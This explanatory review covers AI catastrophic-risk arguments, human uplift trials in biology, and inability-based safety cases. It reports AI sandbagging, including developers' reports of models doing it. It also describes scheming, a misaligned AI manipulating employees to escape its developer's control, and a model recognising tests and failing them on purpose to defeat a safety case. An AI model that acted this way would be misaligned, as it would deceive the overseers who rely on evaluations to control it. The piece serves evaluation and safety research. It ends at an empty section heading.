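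Luuk then lists conditions that would together be enough for a superintelligent AI to gain catastrophic power within minutes or weeks. The AI must exist, and it must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must quickly use that knowledge to gain control over something important, and that knowledge and control together must enable it to cause a catastrophe. Someone or something must then quickly misuse that ability. Luuk thinks it is easiest to intervene while the AI is acquiring knowledge and control. Experiments in the physical world take time however clever the experimenter is, and institutions can require several people to approve an important action.

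Together, these conditions are sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary. Removing any one of them prevents the fast route described here, but a slower catastrophe remains possible, as does one in which a less intelligent system already has the control it needs.

Luuk tested the argument in a simulation. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

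π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore find productive ideas at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however few there are. Each test takes both agents the same amount of time. Even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, where tests were slow, and 9.4 in the digital one. Adding approval requirements to the digital scenario reduced the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

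An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a job takes an ordinary agent 86 days and a superintelligent one 10 days. If both must also wait 32 days for approvals, the totals are 118 and 42 days, so the superintelligent agent is only 2.8 times as fast instead of 8.6. The delay roughly quadruples its time but adds little more than a third to the ordinary agent's. The simulation cannot establish how large either effect would be in reality. It leaves out competition between developers and the reuse of earlier discoveries. In every scenario, a less intelligent agent was also much slower, so limiting intelligence worked too. Luuk replies that such limits would make systems less useful and would not address the KC and C routes.

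A more serious difficulty is that an intelligent system might increase its own control by deceiving people or finding flaws in software. Luuk answers that deceiving one employee achieves little if an action requires approval through several independent channels. He accepts that control-based safety would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit, but he sees no reason to assume this. He also concedes that his argument is weakest in digital settings, such as automated financial transfers, where experiments are fast and no physical step is required. He recommends adding a physical step in these settings, such as a key that a person must turn.

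### Adding autonomy to a tool

Aguirre's and Bengio's proposals both depend on a capable system remaining passive. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could undo this with a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and reports the results back. The goal and the actions would come from outside the Scientist AI, which would still only estimate probabilities. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the risk of each question and answer, and withholding answers when the risk is above a threshold. They add that technical measures alone cannot remove the danger. This check also depends on the operator keeping control of the model, because someone who has a copy can run it without the check.

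Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He gave a 90% chance that combining AI with techniques that already existed in 2025, such as software "wrappers" around language models, would produce human-level agency. Developers could try to train models that plan badly or avoid questions about how to act, but this would also make the models less useful.

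Greater competence can produce autonomy. Aguirre points out that a system needs about 97% reliability at each step to complete a 20-step task half the time. If errors are independent and the system cannot correct them, reducing the error rate from 3% to 0.1% per step increases the length of task it can complete half the time from about 23 steps to about 690. A developer who only wanted a tool to make fewer mistakes would also have built a system that could work alone for much longer.

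The research organisation METR tracks this kind of progress by estimating an AI agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the figure at about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026)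 adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person about 12 hours. It may finish them much faster than a person, so it has not necessarily worked alone for 12 hours, and a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. The lengths of the horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so early growth in that range exaggerated progress. The growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above that range.

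Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Progress is less impressive on tasks that require judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

When Aguirre wrote his essay, he described autonomy as lagging behind generality and intelligence. General models now work as agents, at least in software, on tasks that would take a person more than a working day. His definition of strong autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, so today's leading models probably belong in RT-3 even when a company sells them as chatbots. This stops developers from avoiding the rules by leaving out the software that lets a model act as an agent. It also means that few leading models count as general, intelligent and passive, the kind of system from which Aguirre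 hopes to get much of AI's benefit.

### Commercial pressure

Developers have strong reasons to combine the three properties. A system that does a whole job saves the entire wage, rather than the part saved by a tool that still needs a worker. Aguirre describes the potential reward as a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. Luuk expects similar pressure against his own proposal, because companies want agents that have broad access and aren't slowed down by approval requirements.

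Strict liability is meant to counter this pressure, but it is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding autonomy to a product earns a company $10 billion a year and carries a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, ten times the profit. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year, and adding autonomy is still profitable. Aguirre would make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He also says that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, so he wants licensing to follow.

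Licensing has to apply in competing countries as well. A country that kept the properties apart while others combined them would lose business without gaining much safety, so Aguirre's plan relies on an agreement that includes at least the United States and China. He thinks governments could enforce the computing limit because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Officials can't measure autonomy or generality the way they can measure computing, so they would have to judge them case by case.

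### Routes that do not need all three

Even a perfectly enforced separation would prevent only the catastrophes that require all three properties in one system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a route in which an AI causes harm through a combination of capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The paper warns against assuming that every route requires all of these. Catastrophes could also begin with deliberate misuse, failures inside organisations or competitive pressure to deploy systems too early, and these may not share causes or safeguards.

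In cases of misuse, a person can supply the goal and the autonomy. For example, Righetti's estimate of the risk from engineered viruses involves AI that coaches people and helps them plan, while people do the laboratory work. A passive system could give that help. Aguirre partly accepts this, suggesting that an expert AI for virology should face stricter rules than its tier implies "even if narrow and passive". Luuk's limits on knowledge are more relevant here than his limits on control, which would also help little because the system needs permission only to talk to its user, who already has a laboratory and can do the physical work.

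*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also describes a gradual route. People might hand one decision after another to automated systems because each system was better or cheaper at its task. Each transfer could be reasonable, but together they might weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions or take back authority. Permanently losing the means to do so would be an existential catastrophe by the paper's definition, even if the population were large and prosperous. Narrow systems could cause this without any of them entering Aguirre's triple intersection. To prevent it, people would need to remain able to reverse each transfer, whatever tier the systems were in.

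## Trials of whether AI helps people complete a whole biological task

If people can supply whatever an AI system lacks, the danger depends on how much the system adds to what they could do without it. The most reliable way to measure this uplift is to assign volunteers at random to work with or without AI and compare their results. Several trials have done this with biological tasks, which take both knowledge and manual skill to complete.

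AI can help people with one step of a task without helping them complete it. Suppose a chatbot gives a perfect wedding-cake recipe to people who have never used an oven. A trial that graded their written plans would find a large benefit, while one that counted finished cakes might find none. Small gains at several steps can also multiply into a large gain over the whole task. To measure the overall effect, researchers have to follow people to the end of the task, and if few people finish, they need many participants.

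### A laboratory trial with novices

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Righetti, whose risk estimate appears above, co-wrote the paper.

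The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

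| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is one person, and chance could easily explain it. The difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The third is significant (P = 0.025), but that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so the two groups are no longer exactly as the researchers randomly assigned them. People with AI also finished growing their cells about six days sooner.

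Only one of the first two rows meets a threshold like Righetti's, an extra ten percentage points on a specified laboratory task. Whether a model counts as dangerous can therefore depend on which task is chosen.

The cell-growing result also shows how a real gain at one step can go undetected in the number of people who complete every step. AI made people about 1.25 times as likely to succeed at that task. If it had changed nothing else, and the extra people were as likely as the others to complete the other tasks, the number completing all three would have risen from about five to about six, which is too small a difference for any trial of this size to detect.

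The trial could not reliably detect much larger effects either. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds of completion would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time. By a standard approximation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

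The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI increased success at a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a reduction of about a quarter, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3-fold, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

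They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 steps, all but the final step of assembling DNA. These leads are not independent, because more people in the AI group started the tasks and an early lead carries over to later steps. The result still suggests that AI helped people start the tasks and get further in them, though it did not clearly help them finish.

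Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used it more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Two fifths of them never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

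### Wrong advice and inexperienced hands

The completion rate may have been disappointing because novices lacked skills that no chatbot could teach in writing, or because the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested both explanations using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The paper was a collaboration between SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research organisation.

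They concentrated on assembling DNA, where participants first had to decide which of the supplied materials to use and how to combine them. This decision requires no manual skill, so it is a fair test of the models' advice. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

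However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People remaining, of 77 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used suitable materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

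The original count was 12 successes among 56 people with the right materials, or 21%. Counting only the 29 with a workable approach raised the success rate to 41%. Many failures that looked like poor technique were therefore due to bad planning, and the models had often given incorrect advice in the conversations.

If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the models' mistakes may also have been more careful at the bench, and the others might have failed even with a good plan. A workable approach was also often not enough, since 17 of the 29 people who had one did not finish.

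The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. They have shown that the advice improved, but not that novices who receive it complete more tasks. Still, the 2025 result depended partly on errors that developers have since fixed, so it does not establish a lasting limit on what AI can do for novices.

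### Computer-based tasks

Earlier trials tested plans and answers instead of laboratory work. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each compared people using language models with people using only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference in how well the groups planned biological threats. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, scoring their accuracy on a ten-point scale. Experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Both trials used models far weaker than today's.

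Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had access to a version of its model Claude with no safeguards, and the others did not.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains. The study tested novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each.

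The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. This is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and just over 17% of the time with it, or about three and a half times as often.

Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. On several other sets, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. Many novices evidently failed to elicit the models' best answers or overruled correct ones.

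The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, so better AI cannot explain why their results differ. The tasks are a likelier explanation, because participants in the computer-based study could sometimes give a model a question and copy its answer, while no model could grow cells for participants in the laboratory study.

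Even after a large gain in accuracy, people can still almost always fail a long task. If a task required three independent correct answers with no retries, raising the success rate per answer from 5% to 17% would raise the chance of completing it from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200, an uplift of about fortyfold.

AI did not improve novices' scores on one long virology task. Those with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had given both groups a scientific paper containing much of the information they needed, and they suspect that this removed AI's main advantage, which would have been finding that information. Refusals by some models and a missing part of the instructions also affected the results. If the researchers are right, withholding the model's help would have made little difference to anyone who already had the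 paper.

Zhang and colleagues kept the models' ordinary safeguards in place, but about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The researchers conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly reduced misuse. The participants were answering test questions, many of which had legitimate scientific uses, so the finding is better evidence of how much ordinary biology the models would discuss than of how they would respond to someone with an openly harmful plan.

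### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has moved on to testing people with biology training. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks), it gave biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

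Protocols by the 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of 6 people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best still had two critical failures. The model averaged 4.0 when it worked alone, so the biologists added little to what it could do.

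The scoring resembles the chain models described earlier, since a protocol works only if it avoids every failure. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, which is unrealistic, a protocol would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of being flawless at an average of 6.6 failures and about 1 in 140 at an average of 4.3. At 1.8, the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable, the chance would be about 15%. Removing two or three errors can make a nearly complete plan work but changes little in a bad one, so steady improvement in the average score could produce a sudden rise in the number of usable plans.

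In another Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists with similar training had 16 hours to develop a detailed catastrophic scenario. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. By contrast, most specialists in relevant fields who worked with the model reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. The typical specialist gave the model a score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it "saves expert meaningful time".

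Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model remained below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. In September, Anthropic defined that threshold for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model would cross it if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. The threshold therefore concerns a team that lacks only one capability.

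Anthropic tested this kind of substitution on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using language models. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

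This suggests that AI can fill much of a gap in specialist knowledge, at least in written plans. The trial doesn't measure uplift, because every team had AI, and five teams are too few to establish how large the remaining gap is. The specialists also noticed that two parts of a plan conflicted, which the model had missed. Anthropic saw the same pattern elsewhere in its tests, where people who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors and others carried them forward.

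Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees but criticises how much the conclusion depends on the opinions of a few people. Only three experts rated the model on chemical weapons. One gave it 0, and the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The reviewers also object that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its biological and chemical findings. Anthropic has since released a newer version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

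### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
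| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated both the novices and the AI. The superforecasters came closest, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists overestimated novices the most, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work was to learn. But they expected AI to raise completion by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The researchers later used a statistical model to estimate a 1.3-fold increase, which is closer to the virologists' forecast.

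Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result of the trial, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 5% of people completed the tasks without AI and 25% did with it. They put the risk of an outbreak in that case at 0.7%, a little over twice their original estimate. This increase was smaller than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, perhaps because they thought other steps, or other kinds of people, mattered too.

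The forecasters predicted that if researchers repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These increases are small, and the forecasters may have overcorrected after expecting too much of AI in the first trial. They also made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much of the original failure came from bad advice.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

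People often attribute the gap between AI's test scores and its usefulness in a laboratory to *tacit knowledge*, skill that is hard to teach in words, such as riding a bicycle. If dangerous laboratory work depends on such knowledge, a model that only produces text may not be able to supply it, and a user who still lacks it can't complete the task even if the model supplies everything else.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that tacit knowledge is a poor barrier to rely on. It distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which are expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team. It also ranks skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but need years to learn to diagnose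 an unfamiliar failure. The paper argues that biosecurity professionals have treated all of these as one barrier and so made it look higher than it is.

Their evidence includes the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and the thousands of students who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems. Most of these people had teachers, whereas the participants in the Active Site trial did not, so the trial's results are a better guide to what someone can learn alone.

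Those results partly support each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues appear to be right that beginners can pick up some basic skills in weeks. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours to work. Each skill may be easy enough to learn on its own, even if few people learn all of them in the time available.

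The reanalysis also complicates the opposing argument, because a low completion rate is not evidence that the task requires tacit knowledge if participants were following a plan that could not work. Some of the knowledge that seemed tacit was ordinary information that the models had got wrong, and a better model can supply it in writing.

Professional scientists seem to face a similar gap. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Professionals already have the manual skills, so inexperience cannot be the only reason AI helps less there.

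### Testing novices or experts

Much of the debate has focused on novices because they are by far the largest group, like the weak actors in Sandberg and Nelson's model. If malicious intent is equally rare in every group, a safeguard that keeps novices from succeeding stops most people who have such intent.

Critics of this emphasis reply that trained people will benefit first because they know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and already have most of the skills. If so, waiting for novices to succeed in a trial would mean noticing the danger late. Some past attackers had scientific training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners for similar reasons, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields.

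An invented example of a five-step task shows why the same help can affect the two groups so differently. A trained person has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 5% chance at the fifth, and so finishes about 3% of the time. A novice has a 30% chance at every step and finishes about once in 400 attempts. If AI raises the chance at the fifth step to 50% for both, the trained person's chance of finishing rises tenfold, to 33%, while the novice's rises by two thirds, to 0.4%. A trial with novices would almost certainly miss this improvement, even though it matters a great deal to someone who lacks only one capability.

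The evidence on who gains most is mixed. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, but one warned Anthropic that this could be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells, but all their participants were near-beginners, so the comparison doesn't cover trained biologists.

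Trials with experts are also harder to run. A co-author of the Active Site trial writes in an essay for METR that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Anthropic's trials avoid part of this difficulty by grading written plans, but the company warns that a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and a successful experiment.

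### How to test for a missing capability

None of these trials directly shows whether one missing capability blocks a whole task. In the Active Site trial, AI could help with planning, learning techniques and diagnosing failures, so the completion rate reflects the combined effect of all three. To separate these effects, researchers could give some participants a checked plan, some a skilled coach, some both and some neither. The table gives two invented sets of completion rates for such a trial.

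| Help provided | If people need both | If people need only the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Coach only | 6% | 6% |
| Checked plan only | 6% | 38% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

If people need both the plan and the coach, a developer could prevent most of the gain by withholding either one or by putting a combination gate on the two. If people need only the plan, withholding the coach or adding the combination gate would prevent almost none of the gain. A trial that compared full AI help with none would record 40% against 5% in either case, so the developer could not use it to decide which safeguard to build.

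The reanalysis comes closest to this comparison, because it separates people with a workable plan from those without one. But nobody assigned the plans at random, so people with workable plans may have differed in other ways. A randomized trial with four groups would need many more participants than the Active Site trial, especially if most of them failed. Researchers could run it on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

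The setting would still differ from real misuse, in some ways making the work easier and in others harder. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the core tasks separately, not as one continuous project, so participants had less to do than a person working alone would. But they could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions, and they had only eight weeks. The METR essay suggests that such trials may underestimate what AI can do for people outside them, because users need time to learn to use a model well and other companies take months to build tools around it.

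A trial's results can also be outdated by the time they are published. Four new leading models appeared while the Active Site trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. The METR essay proposes running a trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. It also recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because a good filter takes months to develop. During those months, a new model may supply whatever the participants in the last trial lacked.

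## Safety cases that rest on a missing capability

A developer that wants to release a model before anyone has run a long human trial can argue that the model lacks a capability the harm requires. Safety researchers call this an *inability argument*. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a claim that a system cannot do something "even absent any safeguards". If a harm requires two capabilities, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them, and nobody has to remove a capability or detect a combination.

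### From a risk to a test score

An early worked example is a safety case template about cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues, who worked at GovAI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into claims narrow enough for test results to support.

| Step | Example from the template | Assumption |
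|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk model | AI helps a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure | The list of risk models leaves out no easier route to serious harm |
| Derive the capabilities | Finding security flaws and exploiting them | The attack requires these abilities |
| Build proxy tests | "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a text string hidden in a computer system | A model that fails the exercises would also fail to help in reality |
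| Set a threshold | The performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who is one level more skilled | Help below this level is not dangerous |
| Test the model | An AI agent attempts the exercises with some human oversight | The testers brought out the model's full ability |
| Draw the conclusion | The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | All the assumptions above hold |

Developers begin with the attacks that require the least skill. If the model cannot help with those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to be dangerous in other attacks. This shortcut is least reliable when a skilled attacker lacks only one capability.

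Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline, as well as on what the model cannot do. But harm could occur faster than the developer can respond, and a developer cannot recall a model that other people have already copied.

A low score may also reflect poor testing. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving the model good prompts, useful tools and, for the most serious risks, extra training on the task. Even this may not be enough, since a government could train the model on a private collection of security flaws. Testers may also face commercial pressure to choose exercises the model does badly on.

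The template treats each claim as simply true or false, although its designers suggest that future versions could use probabilities. If the conclusion depends on five claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. If any of them is false, the developer has not ruled out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily happen.

### Whole tasks and necessary parts

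In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct inability arguments from indirect ones. They consider an AI system that works inside the company that built it and manipulates employees in order to escape the company's control. A direct argument would show that the system fails at realistic simulations of the whole attack. An indirect argument would show that it lacks a necessary part, such as:

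- situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is operating
- strategic planning, including the ability to adapt after a setback
- theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want

The researchers prefer direct arguments because indirect ones also depend on the list of parts covering every way the attack could work. A system might succeed by a method that does not require the missing part.

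Strength in one capability can also compensate for weakness in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds only if the system both plans well and reads people well, and that a developer considers a system safe if its chance of doing at least one of these is below 50%. A system with exactly a 50% chance of each would succeed 25% of the time. A system with a 90% chance of reading people well and a 30% chance of planning well would pass as safe, yet succeed 27% of the time. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore want thresholds that account for such compensation, with a margin for improvements after release.

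Direct arguments require a lot of testing. The researchers suggest, as an example of a suitable standard, 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the system never succeeded, testers would need about 4,600 attempts per task to meet this standard. Realistic tests of manipulation require human participants, so a developer might need thousands of people for a single task. Ten failed attempts show little, since a system with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time. The researchers therefore accept indirect arguments as a supplement.

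Both kinds of argument fail if the system deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but Dassanayake and colleagues cite developers' reports that some models had done it. Sandbagging is an especially awkward problem in tests of manipulation because misleading the testers is itself manipulation.

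Testers can look for sandbagging by adding random noise to the numbers that make up a model. Noise should gradually worsen the performance of a model that is doing its best. If performance improves at first, the noise may have disrupted an attempt to underperform. Testers can also check whether performance suddenly improves in settings where the model has less reason to think that someone is watching. Dassanayake and colleagues say that neither method yet provides complete assurance.

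### How developers divide the tests

Developers make a similar distinction between whole tasks and parts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI companies, describes three common methods:

- A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe.
- A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a capability that experts think would remove an important barrier to harm.
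- A *threat simulation assessment* tests a large part of the harmful task from beginning to end, using safe substitutes.

A bottleneck assessment supports an indirect inability argument, and a threat simulation supports a direct one. The Active Site laboratory trial was close to a threat simulation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers who use simulations need not assume they have identified the right bottleneck. Dassanayake and colleagues give the same advantage for direct arguments. The Forum adds that the boundary between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations is not always precise.

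In principle, a developer can start with the least demanding method and move to a more demanding one if the result is not reassuring. If a new model is more capable than every model already considered safe, the developer looks for a remaining bottleneck. If it finds none, it can add safeguards or run a simulation. Simulations take too many resources to repeat for every model, so the Forum suggests they may be most useful as occasional checks on the overall risk from AI.

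Developers usually test one model at a time, although a user may have access to several. Suppose one model completes the design stage of a project 90% of the time and the building stage 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite success rates. If the stages are independent, either model alone finishes the project 9% of the time, but a user who uses the better model for each stage finishes it 81% of the time. Each developer could correctly report that its own model had a bottleneck, even though a user with both models could avoid it.

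Experts may also choose the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that is bad at thinking of new biological threats might still help with another part of the work. Simulations avoid this mistake but can have the same limits as the Active Site trial, such as a ready-made laboratory and too few participants.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit inability arguments for a leading model. It concerned *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument has two premises:

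1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm, however bad its goals are.

DeepMind justified the stealth requirement by comparing AI to employees. Companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employer, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good as those people at avoiding detection. To justify the situational awareness requirement, DeepMind cited earlier research on how an AI might deceive its developers. It then tested the model on five stealth tasks and 11 situational awareness tasks, and released the tests publicly.

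Because of the "or" in the second premise, the safety case appears to need only one of its two findings, no stealth and no awareness, to be right. If each finding has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But both findings come from watching what the model does in artificial tasks. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately failed them could make both findings wrong at once, and the chance of that could be much closer to 20%.

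### The external review

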